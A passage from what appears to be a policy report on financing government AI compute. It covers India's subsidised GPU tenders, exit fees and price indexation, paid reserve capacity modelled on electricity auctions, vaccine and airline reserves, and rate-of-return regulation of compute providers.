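Later rounds corrected several of these oddities. The government accepted new bids every quarter, but only at or below the existing lowest price, according to a 2025 answer in the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house of parliament. Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) lists the second-round prices, IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* lists those for March 2026, and Telecomlive's *Nvidia B200 GPU prices fall 10% in IndiaAI tender* (2026) reports the latest B200 price.

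| Set of eight, on demand (₹ per hour) | January 2025 | May 2025 | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 80 GB | 4,152 | 1,087 | 1,087 | – |
| H100 PCIe | 9,966 | 2,008 | 2,008 | – |
| H100 SXM | 1,360 | 1,224 | 1,224 | – |
| H200 SXM | 1,125 | 1,125 | 1,125 | – |
| B200 SXM | – | 2,584 | 2,584 | 2,326 |

Oddly, the newer H200 stayed cheaper than the H100 throughout. In the second round, one bidder, Cyfuture, undercut the earlier prices of several single chips by exactly 10%, and that of AMD's MI300X by exactly 20%. Cyfuture seems to have based these bids more on the published prices than on what each chip costs to run.

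The government then paid part of the bill. The standard subsidy was up to 40%, rising to 100% for companies training foundation models (large general-purpose models), according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. The minister told parliament that users paid an average of ₹65 an hour, according to siliconindia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push*. Under the original tender document, quoted by Business Standard in August 2024, the government would pay only for services that approved users had used, so the providers bore the risk of low demand.

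### Cheap chips without enough users

The mission attracted far more chips than its target of 10,000. It had 34,333 by May 2025 and more than 38,000 by December, nearly 25,000 of them operational, according to *Govt likely to open bids to onboard nearly 12,000-15,000 Nvidia GPUs* (Aryan, 2026).

Two of the original ten providers, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had yet to deploy their chips when officials raised the matter at a review meeting. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reports that the two companies pointed to their contractual deadline of August 7, 2025, six months after the government's letter of intent. Providers can gain by waiting under a deadline like this. If equivalent compute gets 30% cheaper each year, a provider that buys six months later saves about 16%, and it gives up little income if there are few customers yet.

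The low prices may also be a poor guide to the cost of adding new chips. Of the 18,693 accelerators offered in the first round, 14,461 were already installed. Their owners had already paid for them, so renting them out at any price above running costs was better than leaving them idle. A company buying new hardware has to recover the purchase price as well. At the 2024 list price of about $32,000, an H100 needs to earn roughly $8,400 a year for five years to give investors a 10% return. At ₹153 an hour, or $1.76, the provider would have to rent it out 55% of the time to cover the chip, before paying for electricity, staff or the rest of the server.

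Official figures suggest use was far below that. By August 2026, the government had approved 237 projects for a total of 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The 25,000 operational chips could supply that in about 16 days. The total may leave out time given to companies building foundation models, in which case the gap would be smaller.

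In October 2026, an official said there was "not enough uptake" of accelerators in India, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) described Indian AI companies struggling to get chips. Both accounts could be true if the companies needed something different from what the mission offered.

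Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant interviewed in *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), said a seven-day limit on leases made it risky to adapt existing models, and that startups wanted predictable access more than lower prices. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, said many of the chips were better suited to running models than training them, and he wanted firmer guarantees of reliability. The bidding had lowered the hourly price, but an hour is worth much less to a researcher if the machine might be unavailable next week. Subbarao suggested giving safety researchers, among others, a basic allocation with very little paperwork.

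Rental prices outside India rose. The mission's H100 price was still ₹153 per chip in March 2026, while the market price reached $3.28 in September. A rule that only lets prices fall stops working well when costs rise. Telecomlive reports that executives at some of the qualified bidders doubted the latest B200 price was sustainable, and *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender* adds that bidders worried about rising costs and short contracts.

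In response, the government was likely to encourage providers to sell capacity to foreign customers at commercial rates, and it changed the terms of the latest round so that it would buy five years of accelerator time in advance, according to Business Standard. Buying in advance would move the risk of low demand from providers to taxpayers, and it comes close to paying for capacity held in reserve.

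The round covers 10,000 accelerators, which could run for a total of 438 million hours over five years. At the on-demand price of ₹168 an hour for an MI300X, that would cost ₹73.6 billion, or 71% of the mission's whole budget. At April's B200 price, it would cost ₹127 billion, more than the whole budget. A five-year price should be lower than an on-demand price, and users would pay part of it. But the government would still be committed to hardware that may lose most of its value before the contract ends.

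Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, warn that schemes like India's may simply subsidize already powerful companies. Jio belongs to Reliance and Tata Communications to Tata, two of India's largest business groups. Smaller companies could join by matching the lowest price, though a large group can run a contract at a loss for longer.

### Leaving the example cluster after three years

A buyer who commits to a flat price for five years can end up overpaying. In year four, the fee for the example cluster is still $26.4 million, but a new entrant could supply the same capacity for $15.3 million.

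A buyer who can leave without penalty would probably do so. If it leaves after three years, the provider still has $45.8 million to recover, but the hardware is worth only $22.8 million under the falling prices assumed here, so the provider loses $23.0 million. If the buyer has to stay, it overpays by the same amount in present value. The remedies below change who takes the loss, and a few prevent it.

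### Falling prices and indexes

The simplest remedy is a price that falls each year, as in the tilted annuity. Under that schedule, the provider still has $22.8 million to recover after year three. The hardware is worth the same amount, so neither side loses if the buyer leaves at that point.

This works only if the forecast is roughly right. If equivalent compute gets 50% cheaper each year instead of 30%, the hardware is worth about $10.1 million after three years, and the provider loses $12.7 million if the buyer leaves, compared with $35.7 million under a flat fee. So even a fairly bad forecast is better than assuming that prices will stay the same. The remaining drawback is that the buyer pays $97.8 million in the first three years, when the provider has yet to prove itself.

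Indexation replaces the forecast with a measured price:

Payment in year t = first payment × (index in year t / index in year 1)

The buyer then never pays much more than the market price, but the provider no longer knows whether it will recover its investment. If the first payment is $44.7 million and the index falls 50% a year, the five payments have a present value of only $73 million. A provider that feared this would ask for a higher first payment or a minimum price.

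The index can also rise. If it went up 35% after the first year, the buyer would owe $60.3 million in year two, almost twice the $31.3 million it might have budgeted. A government could limit the payment to within 20% of the planned amount, or between $25.0 million and $37.6 million. That protects its budget, but in a shortage the provider could still earn $22.7 million more than the upper limit by renting to someone else.

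The choice of index matters as well, because a large provider could influence one based on its own advertised rents.

Indexing the fee to electricity prices or wages is easier to defend, because the provider has little control over either. The example cluster needs about 5 megawatts. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $3.5 million for a full year of use. If the price of electricity doubled, a provider on a fixed fee would have to absorb the extra $3.5 million a year, and it would probably bid higher to cover that risk. Adjusting the fee for electricity prices alone would let it bid lower.

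### Short terms and new hardware

A short contract lets the buyer benefit from falling prices without predicting them. The provider takes the risk that the buyer will leave, and charges for it. If that risk raised the cost of capital from 10% to 15%, the first payment on the falling schedule would rise from $44.7 million to $49.1 million.

The buyer also has to renew at the market price when the contract ends. H100 rents rose by more than 60% between January and September 2026, so a safety team that signed at January's price and renewed in September would have lost more than a third of its computing power on the same budget. Short terms suit a research project with a clear end date but are a poor choice for emergency compute, because an emergency could itself cause a shortage.

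A hardware replacement clause requires the provider to install new chips partway through the contract. If the buyer wants the example cluster replaced after three years, new hardware with the same computing power would by then cost $34.3 million. If the provider could not resell either set of chips, the flat fee would have to rise from $26.4 million to $33.2 million a year. If it could sell the old cluster for $22.8 million and the two-year-old replacement for $13.9 million at the end, the fee could stay the same. The cost of the clause therefore depends almost entirely on resale, and chips with special government security modules may have no resale market, unlike ordinary accelerators.

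If the clause only requires "current hardware", the provider can pick the cheapest new chip, which may have too little memory for the buyer's models. Naming a particular chip could leave the buyer with outdated hardware in year four. The clause could instead specify a minimum speed on a few agreed tasks, along with memory and network requirements, which would leave the provider some choice of hardware. In a secure facility, the schedule also has to allow time to inspect and accredit the new equipment.

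### Exit fees

An exit fee lets the buyer leave and compensates the provider for its loss:

Exit fee = investment still to recover − current value of the hardware

For the example cluster on a flat fee, this gives:

| Buyer leaves after year | Still to recover ($ million) | Value of hardware ($ million) | Exit fee ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.6 | 65.3 | 18.3 |
| 2 | 65.6 | 40.6 | 25.0 |
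| 3 | 45.8 | 22.8 | 23.0 |
| 4 | 24.0 | 9.7 | 14.2 |

(The last row looks slightly off because of rounding.)

A buyer who leaves after year three pays $23.0 million and can then get two more years of the same capacity elsewhere for $22.8 million in present value. The total of $45.8 million equals the cost of staying, so lower prices alone give the buyer no reason to leave. The buyer can still leave if it no longer needs the capacity or if the provider does poor work, and the contract should waive the fee for poor work.

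The two sides can fix this schedule in advance or calculate the hardware's value on the day. A fixed schedule avoids an argument, but after a year like 2026 a provider could collect a fee for a loss it didn't suffer. If the used cluster were worth $50 million after year three, the provider could sell it for more than it had left to recover, so the correct fee would be zero.

The contract also needs a fee that the provider pays if it leaves, because a shortage could tempt it to do so. Under the falling schedule, if rents rose 35%, the fee would have to be at least $29.0 million to keep the provider in the contract in year two.

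European buyers would need to distinguish these payments for unrecovered hardware from charges for moving data. EU rules have phased out charges that lock customers into one cloud company, although Sochat and Milroy say moving data remains expensive. A contract should list the two separately.

The provider must also believe that the government will pay. A department funded one year at a time may have no money for an exit fee in the year it cancels, since a budget cut is a likely reason for canceling. For the flat-fee contract, the department would need to set aside up to $25.0 million at the start, almost a full year's payment.

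## Payment for capacity held in reserve

An availability payment compensates a provider for keeping computing capacity ready, whether or not anyone uses it, while hourly prices cover computing that someone uses.

A government might need a lot of computing power at short notice. For example, a developer might give official testers two weeks with a new model before releasing it. After an incident, investigators might have to run a model many thousands of times to find out why it misbehaved. Or someone might discover a flaw that affects most AI models, and dozens of safety teams would want to study it at the same time.

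Ordinary cloud services meet these needs poorly. Sochat and Milroy point out that customers often have to request permission to use scarce chips, and that a provider can approve the request without having any machines free. If Google's service falls below the promised standard, Google compensates customers with credits for more cloud computing, which would be little help in an emergency.

### Idle, interruptible or prepaid

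The simplest reserve is dedicated idle capacity, meaning machines that only the government may use. The government can start work on them within minutes, and they can be kept in a secure building, but it pays for them all year, even when it isn't using them.

With an interruption right, the provider rents the machines to other customers but has to hand them over when the government asks for them. Cloud companies already sell computing on similar terms. A "spot" customer rents spare machines at a discount, which Sochat and Milroy put at up to nearly 90%, and the provider can take them back at any time. Under an interruption right, the government would decide when the provider takes the machines back.

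In a take-or-pay contract, the buyer promises to pay for a minimum amount whether or not it uses it:

Payment = price per hour × the larger of hours used and minimum hours

If a government committed to buying 70% of the example cluster's hours in the first year, it would owe at least $31.3 million, even if it used none of them. Such a commitment suits a steady need, such as a program that tests several models each month. It doesn't guarantee that machines will be available on a particular day unless the contract says so.

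Take-or-pay contracts are common in natural gas, and they often let buyers take gas later that they have already paid for. The same arrangement would be a bad deal for accelerator hours, because if equivalent compute gets 30% cheaper each year, $10 million of unused hours would be worth $4.9 million two years later. A compute buyer should instead ask for the unused amount as a dollar credit toward newer chips.

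(A law that halted AI training would also leave accelerators idle, but nobody would be buying readiness, so the case for paying is different.)

### What the provider needs

The payment for a year of readiness should be:

Payment = holding cost + lost profit − income from interruptible use

The holding cost covers the hardware, including a normal return for investors, and the expense of keeping the machines ready. Lost profit is what the provider could have earned above that cost by selling the capacity normally. It would be close to zero in a competitive market, but $15.6 million a year on the example cluster if rents were 35% above the provider's costs.

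On a schedule that follows falling chip prices, the cluster's hardware costs $44.7 million in the first year. The government would pay all of this if the machines sat idle. If other customers used them on interruptible terms all year, the payment would depend on the discount those customers wanted:

| Use of the cluster while it waits | Income from other customers ($ million) | Government's payment ($ million) |
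|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7 |
| Rented at a 90% discount | 4.5 | 40.2 |
| Rented at a 50% discount | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Rented at a 5% discount | 42.4 | 2.2 |

(The figures cover hardware only and assume that lost profit is zero and that the government never calls.)

Spot customers get large discounts partly because they can lose their machines on any day, for any reason. Customers who could lose them only in a declared emergency, for at most 30 days a year, should accept a much smaller discount.

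If the government calls on the reserved capacity, it also has to pay for the time it uses. Thirty days of the example cluster cost $44.7 million × 30/365, or about $3.7 million. Adding the cost of a 5% discount for the rest of the year brings the total to $5.7 million.

The displaced customers then need compensation. Suppose they had reserved their machines in advance and now have to rent replacements on demand. At the Amazon prices Sochat and Milroy report for a server with eight H100s, renting on demand costs 1.7 to 2.9 times as much as reserving. The extra cost over 30 days would be roughly $2.7–7.1 million. This assumes replacements are available, which they might not be if the emergency has caused a shortage.

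Even so, for rare events, interrupting a cluster's regular work costs far less than keeping machines idle. Excluding the standing discount, dedicated machines would cost less only if the government needed the cluster for at least four months a year.

Instead of leaving dedicated machines idle, the government could lend them to safety researchers who agree to stop when asked. The electricity would cost up to $3.5 million a year.

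### Paying power plants to be ready

Electricity grid operators have paid for readiness in this way for years. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 US states and Washington, DC, holds auctions in which power plant owners promise to have their plants available in a future year. Winners receive a capacity payment on top of what they earn from selling electricity. Customers can also take part by promising to cut their use when the grid is short of power. This arrangement, known as demand response, made up 5% of the capacity committed in the July 2026 auction.

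That auction set a price of $325 per megawatt per day, for a total of $16.4 billion, according to PJM (2026). One megawatt therefore earns about $119,000 a year. The example cluster uses about 5 megawatts, so holding it idle would cost nearly $9 million per megawatt in the first year, 75 times the auction payment. A power plant lasts for decades and keeps selling electricity while it collects the payment, whereas an idle accelerator loses value quickly and has no other income.

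PJM does not pay for a plant's full size. It multiplies the size by a rating of how reliably that type of plant performs when the grid is under most strain:

Payment = size × reliability rating × price

*27/28 BRA Results* (Langbein, 2025) reports an average rating of 77.2% across the system for the December 2025 auction. At that auction's price of $333.44 per megawatt per day, a 100-megawatt plant with the average rating would receive $9.4 million a year, instead of the $12.2 million it would receive if its full capacity counted.

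The rating matters because plants can fail together. During a severe winter storm in December 2022, nearly a quarter of PJM's generating capacity was out of service, and much of that was gas plants that the cold had affected in similar ways. PJM imposed about $1.8 billion in penalties on owners who had failed to deliver, and a settlement later reduced them by roughly a third. Reserve compute could fail together too if, for example, every site ran the same flawed cloud software, so it would be safer to split the reserve between two providers with different systems than between two buildings run by one provider.

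The auctions have also recently failed to buy enough capacity. PJM first missed its reliability target in December 2025, when it bought 6,623 megawatts too little, and in July 2026 it was 6,831 megawatts short. Demand had grown faster than supply, mainly because of AI. Calpine Energy Solutions (2025), an energy supplier, reports that data centers accounted for 5,100 of the 5,250 megawatts added to forecast peak demand before the December auction.

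Higher prices could not have closed the gap quickly. Both auctions ended at a price cap that PJM had agreed on with state governors and the federal regulator. Without the cap, the December price would have been $529.80, according to Calpine. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) warns that a low cap can discourage investment, but it also shows that owners had offered only 810 megawatts above the cap, enough to close about an eighth of the gap. A higher price might have brought in more plants, but only in later years.

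A government that waited for an AI emergency before seeking reserve compute would have the same problem, because it could not buy chips that had not been made yet at any price. It would do better to sign contracts while chips are plentiful.

PJM is also developing rules under which large new data centers could connect to the grid if they agreed to cut their electricity use when supplies run short. This is also an interruption right, but the data center receives a connection instead of a fee. It could be a good model for compute, since providers lose a lot of money when a site opens late. But a reserve cluster at such a site might lose power during a grid emergency, so the compute contract would need to require backup power.

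### Vaccine factories on standby

The EU used a similar idea after COVID-19 in its EU FAB program, which pays manufacturers to keep vaccine production lines ready for a future health emergency. HaDEA, the EU agency that manages the contracts, says in *Framework contract signed under EU4Health to guarantee a fast response* (2023) that those signed in June 2023 cover 325 million doses a year and three types of vaccine.

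Between emergencies, the EU pays vaccine manufacturers to keep their equipment up to date, train staff, watch their supply chains and, where necessary, hold stockpiles. In an emergency, it buys vaccines under separate purchase contracts. The manufacturers also give the EU a priority right to have vaccines made, according to the Belgian medicines agency, FAMHP.

The cost of the readiness is unclear. HaDEA (2022) described €160 million as the yearly budget when it invited bids, but the European Commission (2022) called the same amount the overall budget in a factsheet. The EU budgeted about 49 cents a year for each dose of annual capacity if the amount is yearly, or about 12 cents if it covers an initial four-year term, but neither figure is a contract price.

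Under one such contract, two Spanish companies, Reig Jofre and CZ Vaccines, agreed to deliver their doses within twelve months of activation, according to Catalonia.health's *Reig Jofre and Zendal appointed by the EU*. Reig Jofre reserved up to 30% of the yearly capacity of a new plant in Barcelona. The contract lasts four years, and the EU can extend it to eight. That is reasonable for a vaccine plant, but an accelerator would probably be close to worthless after eight years in reserve.

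There is little evidence on whether EU FAB works. By the time of the European Commission's *Review of the implementation of the operations* (2025), the EU had never activated its emergency framework for medical supplies. The companies have promised to deliver within twelve months but have not had to do so in an emergency.

An older US program has been tested. From 2012, the government supported an Emergent BioSolutions plant in Baltimore so that it could make vaccines in a pandemic. In 2021, the plant contaminated a batch of COVID-19 vaccine, and regulators halted production for months. The government had reserved a building and equipment, but the plant could not make safe vaccines on schedule.

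Regular work is one way to keep a reserve ready. The EU also funds DURABLE, a network of laboratories that stay ready to analyze new diseases, at a cost of €25 million over four years. In the meantime, the laboratories study real outbreaks. The European Commission's *HERA work plan for 2025* (2025) credits them with a major part in analyzing a new strain of mpox. Similarly, if safety researchers used a compute reserve every week, they would find broken machines and missing software before an emergency.

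### Rewarding airlines with ordinary business

The US military would need more aircraft in a major war than it could afford to own in peacetime. Through the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from the early 1950s, airlines pledge planes and crews that the military can call up in three stages, from a regional crisis to full national mobilization. The airlines fly the planes as normal until they are called up. In the first two stages, an aircraft has to be ready within 24 hours of receiving its mission.

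The military gives participating airlines preference for its peacetime passenger and cargo flights instead of paying them a standby fee. Airlines that pledge more capacity receive a larger share. In fiscal 2007, the military guaranteed about $379 million of business and expected to award an additional $2 billion or more. It also pays for the flights when it calls up a plane.

Unlike EU FAB, this reserve has been tested in practice several times. The military called up planes for the Gulf War in 1990–91, for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and for the evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021. In the Gulf War, civilian aircraft carried roughly two-thirds of the passengers and a quarter of the cargo. In 2021, 18 airliners carried evacuees onward from bases outside Afghanistan so that military planes could concentrate on flights from Kabul.

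After the Gulf War, airlines in the program complained that they had lost customers to competitors while their planes were away. The reward for taking part also shrinks when the military buys fewer flights. World Airways, which relied heavily on military charters, closed in 2014 after that business declined. The Government Accountability Office found in 2013 that the military had been flying its own planes more than its training required, which left less work for the airlines that had pledged theirs.

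A government could make the same trade with cloud companies, since it already spends a lot on ordinary computing. It might reserve some contracts for providers that grant an interruption right. If a provider makes a 10% profit on government work, $57 million of extra business would cover the $5.7 million cost of a 30-day call on the example cluster, though not the compensation. In a year without a call, $22 million of extra business would be enough.

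The arrangement may cost the government money even though the budget shows no charge for it. If fewer companies could bid and prices rose by 10%, the government would pay the same $5.7 million through its ordinary cloud bill. Small providers with few machines to pledge could also lose government business to the largest ones.

### Reserving performance instead of chips

A reserve of accelerators becomes less useful each year as AI models grow, even if every chip still works. At the rate of price decline assumed for the example cluster, $100 million buys 2.9 times as much computing power after three years, so the cluster would then supply only about a third as much as a new one of the same price. A provider could fulfil a contract for a fixed number of chips, but testers might be unable to run the latest models on them.

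The contract should therefore specify delivered performance, with the same kind of speed, memory and network requirements as a hardware replacement clause, and set a time limit for getting started. Without the memory and network requirements, a provider could meet the speed target with many small groups of old chips, which would be no use for a model that needs one large, tightly connected cluster.

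The government also has to decide whether to raise the performance target over time. If it needs only the same performance each year, perhaps to search existing software for flaws, the cost falls by 30% a year. If it needs to keep up with the newest models, it could raise the target by 43% a year, which matches the yearly increase in what the same money buys. The cost would then stay at about $44.7 million.

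At set refresh dates, perhaps every 18 months, the two sides could update the test model, raise the target if necessary and retire chips that no longer meet it. The provider could move the retired chips to commercial work.

An interruption right that covers a share of the provider's whole fleet needs less of this. A right to 5% of the fleet's computing power improves whenever the provider buys new chips, just as the military's reserve improves when airlines buy new planes. The contract should prevent the provider from meeting its share with only its oldest machines.

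Payment can depend on performance too, measured by surprise drills instead of PJM's reliability ratings. If an idle cluster delivered 80% of the promised speed within the agreed time, the government would pay 80% of the $44.7 million, or $35.7 million.

Drills also discourage a provider from secretly renting out machines that the government is paying it to keep idle. A month's rent on the example cluster is about $3.7 million. With one surprise drill a year, the chance of getting caught in any month is one in twelve, so the penalty would have to exceed $44.7 million, the whole year's payment. With four drills, just over $11 million would be enough. Monitoring and security also need readiness tests, but there an inspector has to judge people as well as machines.

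### Taking machines from a paying customer

Handing over cloud machines takes more steps than unloading passengers and handing over a plane. The provider has to save the customer's work, erase any data left in the machines' memory and storage, and load the government's software. If it rushes, the next user could get access to the customer's model weights. The government's data faces the same risk when the machines are returned.

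Interruptible machines are poorly suited to housing a dangerous model in an emergency, because a provider cannot turn a commercial data hall into a highly secure facility overnight. Housing such a model requires dedicated capacity, though perhaps only a small amount. Interruptible machines are better suited to less sensitive work, such as checking public software for flaws.

A customer can also lose much more than the capacity the government takes. Sochat and Milroy note that in some large scientific simulations, losing one machine can make the whole job fail. A large training run has a similar weakness if its software cannot adapt to missing machines. Suppose a developer is using all 100 megawatts of a site and the government takes 5. The other 95 might do no useful work until the developer reorganizes the job, so the developer could lose the use of 20 times as much capacity as the government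 took. The provider should be free to choose which machines to hand over, so that it can start with those running small jobs that are easy to pause.

It might be best to pause the provider's own work first. Google, for example, could pause some of its internal research without breaking a promise to any customer. It would still lose time against its competitors, so it would presumably want compensation.

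Capacity used by outside customers is harder to free up because large developers often pay for dedicated capacity, and a provider that took it away would breach the contract. New contracts could let a government call on the capacity, but a provider with several years left on its existing contracts would have little to offer at first. Some customers would also need exemptions, including hospitals and any developer using its machines to deal with the emergency.

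A government might be able to compel a provider instead. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) argues that the US president could use this 1950 law to buy accelerators ahead of other customers. The president would have to find that the chips are scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government could not otherwise get them without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The proposal is to buy chips for a public cloud, and it is less clear that the law could be used to take over machines that customers are renting.

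Unlike an ordinary interruption clause, the Act protects a company from liability when obeying a government order makes it break another contract. But it doesn't give the displaced customer a replacement, and the government would be working out the technical steps during the emergency. The Act also lets the government commit to future purchases. Commitments above $50 million need congressional approval, although presidents often waive that requirement. The example cluster would stay under that threshold for its first year but not for its first two years combined.

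## Regulated returns

When a reserve contract ends, the provider has to find another use for its chips. Electricity, gas and water companies usually get a longer commitment, in which a regulator sets their prices high enough to repay their investment and give them a set rate of profit on it, often for decades. A government could make a similar commitment to compute providers and require monitoring, security or reserved capacity in return.

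The regulator works out how much revenue the company may collect in a year:

Allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + allowed return × asset base

The asset base is the part of the investment that customers have not yet repaid. Depreciation is the part they repay this year, so next year's asset base is smaller by that amount.

### One price review

Jamison, in an introduction to this kind of regulation for electricity companies, covers the decisions that make up a price review. For a provider that owns the example cluster ($100 million of accelerators with a five-year life), they might go like this:

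1. The regulator picks a test period, such as one year, and uses its costs and sales to set prices.
2. It decides which equipment counts. The provider has bought $110 million of accelerators, but $10 million of them are in a warehouse waiting for power. Only equipment that is "used and useful" to customers enters the asset base, so the base is $100 million. The regulator also leaves out imprudent purchases, meaning those that a sensible manager would not have made with the information available at the time.
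3. It spreads the $100 million over five years, which gives $20 million of depreciation.
4. It sets the allowed return at 10%, or $10 million in the first year.
5. It checks the running costs, using much the same tests as a cost-plus audit. Electricity costs $3.5 million, and a pair of guards around the clock costs $2.1 million.
6. It adds these up to get $35.6 million and divides by expected sales to get a price.

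In the second year the asset base is $80 million, the return is $8 million and the allowed revenue falls to $33.6 million. Regulators usually fix the rules for several years at a time.

US regulators applying the prudence test refused to let electricity companies recover about $19 billion of spending, much of it on nuclear plants. The companies then canceled many of their plans to build more.

Setting the allowed return takes the most judgment. Most European energy regulators use an average of what shareholders and lenders require, according to CEER (2025), the regulators' association:

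Allowed return = equity share × cost of equity + debt share × cost of debt

The cost of equity is the return on a safe investment plus a premium for risk. If safe bonds pay 4%, the stock market returns 5 percentage points more, and the provider's shares swing twice as much as the market, shareholders need 4% + 2 × 5%, or 14%. If lenders want 6% and the provider raises half its money from lenders and half from shareholders, the average is 10%, leaving out tax. Most of these regulators also allow for tax by dividing the cost of equity by one minus the tax rate. At a 25% tax rate, that would raise the 14% to 18.7%.

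Depreciation makes up 56% of the cluster's first-year revenue. Energy Consumers Australia's *Evaluation of accelerated depreciation* (2017) lists three Australian network decisions in which it made up between 12% and 24%. If a regulator gets depreciation somewhat wrong, the bill therefore changes little for a gas pipeline but a lot for accelerators.

The resulting price may also be far from the market price. If the provider sells 70% of the hours on the cluster's roughly 2,400 accelerators, $35.6 million works out at $2.44 an hour, excluding the cost of the building. Similar chips rented for $6.75 an hour in September 2026. At the regulated price, demand would far exceed supply, and someone would have to decide who got the chips. That might suit a government that wanted to put safety researchers first, but the provider would much rather sell to someone else.

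### Why the schedule seems not to matter

The choice of depreciation schedule doesn't affect whether a provider with captive customers gets its money back, as long as the allowed return equals the cost of capital. Economists call this the invariance proposition. In *Statement of Richard Schmalensee, Ph.D*, Schmalensee (2022) goes through the proof he published in 1989.

Let B be the asset base at the start of a year, B′ the asset base at the start of the next year, and r both the allowed return and the cost of capital. Depreciation is B − B′, so the payment for capital is:

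rB + (B − B′) = (1 + r)B − B′

The payment arrives at the end of the year, so its value at the start of that year is:

B − B′/(1 + r)

At the start of the next year, that year's payment is worth B′ minus a similar term. Discounting back one more year turns this B′ into B′/(1 + r), which cancels the same term above. This happens every year until the asset base reaches zero, leaving only the first B, the original investment.

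Even absurd schedules work:

| Depreciation of the example cluster | Payments in years 1 to 5 ($ million) | Present value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| All in year one | 110, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100 |
| Straight-line | 30, 28, 26, 24, 22 | 100 |
| All in year five | 10, 10, 10, 10, 110 | 100 |

The result also holds if the cost of capital changes, provided the regulator changes the allowed return to match. If investors began to require 12% in year three, the straight-line payment would rise from $26.0 million to $27.2 million, and the provider would still break even.

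Schmalensee wrote his statement for Australia's energy networks during an argument about how the regulator should estimate the allowed return. Staff at the Australian Energy Regulator replied in AER (2022). They disagreed with him about what the 1989 paper implied for that estimate but described the paper's main result the same way.

The proof assumes no risk, competition or taxes, as Schmalensee acknowledges. Awerbuch (1992), in *Depreciation and Profitability under Rate of Return Regulation*, doubts that the proof is much use for policy, and finds that a related claim about the company's overall rate of return can fail when the company owns several assets. For accelerators, the assumption of no competition is the bigger problem. Under the last schedule in the table, customers would pay $110 million in year five for computing power they could buy from a new entrant for $10.7 million.

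### When customers can leave

Ordinary straight-line depreciation has a milder version of the same problem. If equivalent compute gets 30% cheaper each year, the regulated price starts below the competitive price, at $30.0 million against $44.7 million, but is above it from year three on.

After year three, the asset base is still $40 million. If customers can buy new capacity elsewhere, the provider has to match the competitive price to keep them. The last two payments at that price are worth only $22.8 million, so the other $17.2 million is a stranded cost, an investment the provider can no longer recover.

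Incenta's *Draft decision on AGN SA* (2026), a consultant's report for Australian gas companies, distinguishes physical stranding, when nobody uses an asset, from economic stranding, when the owner can't recover its cost. Either can happen without the other. Incenta also points out that spreading depreciation over the right number of years isn't enough to recover the cost if competition will force prices down before those years are up. In the example cluster, the provider loses $17.2 million even though the chips still work and the five-year life is correct by assumption.

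The same problem affects a provider that buys some chips every year. Suppose it adds an equal amount of computing power each year and retires it after five. It paid far more for the computing power in its older chips than for the same amount in its newest ones, and under straight-line depreciation its customers are still repaying that. Its average price is therefore about 27% above what a new entrant would charge. With a tilted annuity, the two prices would match. Nezlobin, Rajan and Reichelstein (2012) analyze this kind of repeated investment in general in *Dynamics of Rate-of-Return Regulation*, and find that the depreciation rule determines whether regulated prices end up above or below the long-run cost of adding capacity.

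Straight-line depreciation can suit some industries. Allen Consulting Group (2003) expected it to keep an energy network's prices fairly constant over the long term. That is reasonable for cables and pipes, whose unit cost doesn't fall by 30% a year.

### The window of opportunity

A regulator that responds late to competition and technical change may be unable to let a company recover its full investment. The economists Michael Crew and Paul Kleindorfer made this argument in 1992 about regulated companies, especially telephone companies. *Stranding risk depreciation vs uplift* (Hird, Lam and Zhang, 2021) quotes their conclusion that such a company must recover more of its investment in the early years to remain viable. Crew and Kleindorfer call the time a regulator can afford to wait the "window of opportunity". After it closes, the company can't recover its full investment under any depreciation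 schedule, because the prices needed to do so would drive customers away.

The length of the window depends on how soon customers can leave. In a fully competitive market it closes at once, because the competitive price only just repays the investment, so the provider can never make up for a year of charging less. But suppose the example cluster is in a secure facility, and rivals need two years to get their own facilities accredited. Customers are then captive for those two years, after which the provider can expect to recover only $40.6 million more.

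If the regulator starts with straight-line depreciation and changes its mind after one year, the asset base is $80 million. Customers would have to pay $47.4 million in year two, up from $30.0 million in year one, for no more than $40.6 million to be left unrecovered, which is unpleasant but possible. If the regulator waits until the end of year two, $60 million remains and the provider loses $19.4 million whatever the regulator does next.

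Regulators don't like sudden price rises, as two recent Australian decisions show. Gas networks there asked to recover their investment sooner because they expect to lose customers as households switch to electricity. According to Incenta, the Australian Energy Regulator rejected the request from AGN SA, in South Australia, because it wasn't convinced that stranding would happen. It accepted that Evoenergy, in Canberra, faced a real risk, but capped the price rise from faster recovery at 4% a year above inflation. The regulator knew this would leave more of the cost unrecovered than necessary. Under the same cap, the cluster's payment in year two would be $31.2 million, and $16.2 million would be stranded.

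Incenta's report calls the regulator's reasoning seriously flawed, which is unsurprising because its clients want to be paid sooner. The regulator's caution has some merit, since faster recovery makes today's customers pay for a decline that may not come. Gas networks last for decades, so a regulator can usually wait five years for better evidence and still act. AGN SA's plan covers the five years to mid-2031. But a single period of that length would cover an accelerator's whole life, so the regulator would have to get the recovery schedule roughly right the first time.

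A regulator can also keep the schedule unchanged and allow the company a higher return for taking the risk. New Zealand's Commerce Commission added an allowance like this for Chorus, the country's main telecom network company. If the example cluster's customers were certain to leave after year three, its allowed return for those three years would have to be about 16.4% instead of 10%. If there were a 50% chance of them leaving, 13.2% would be enough.

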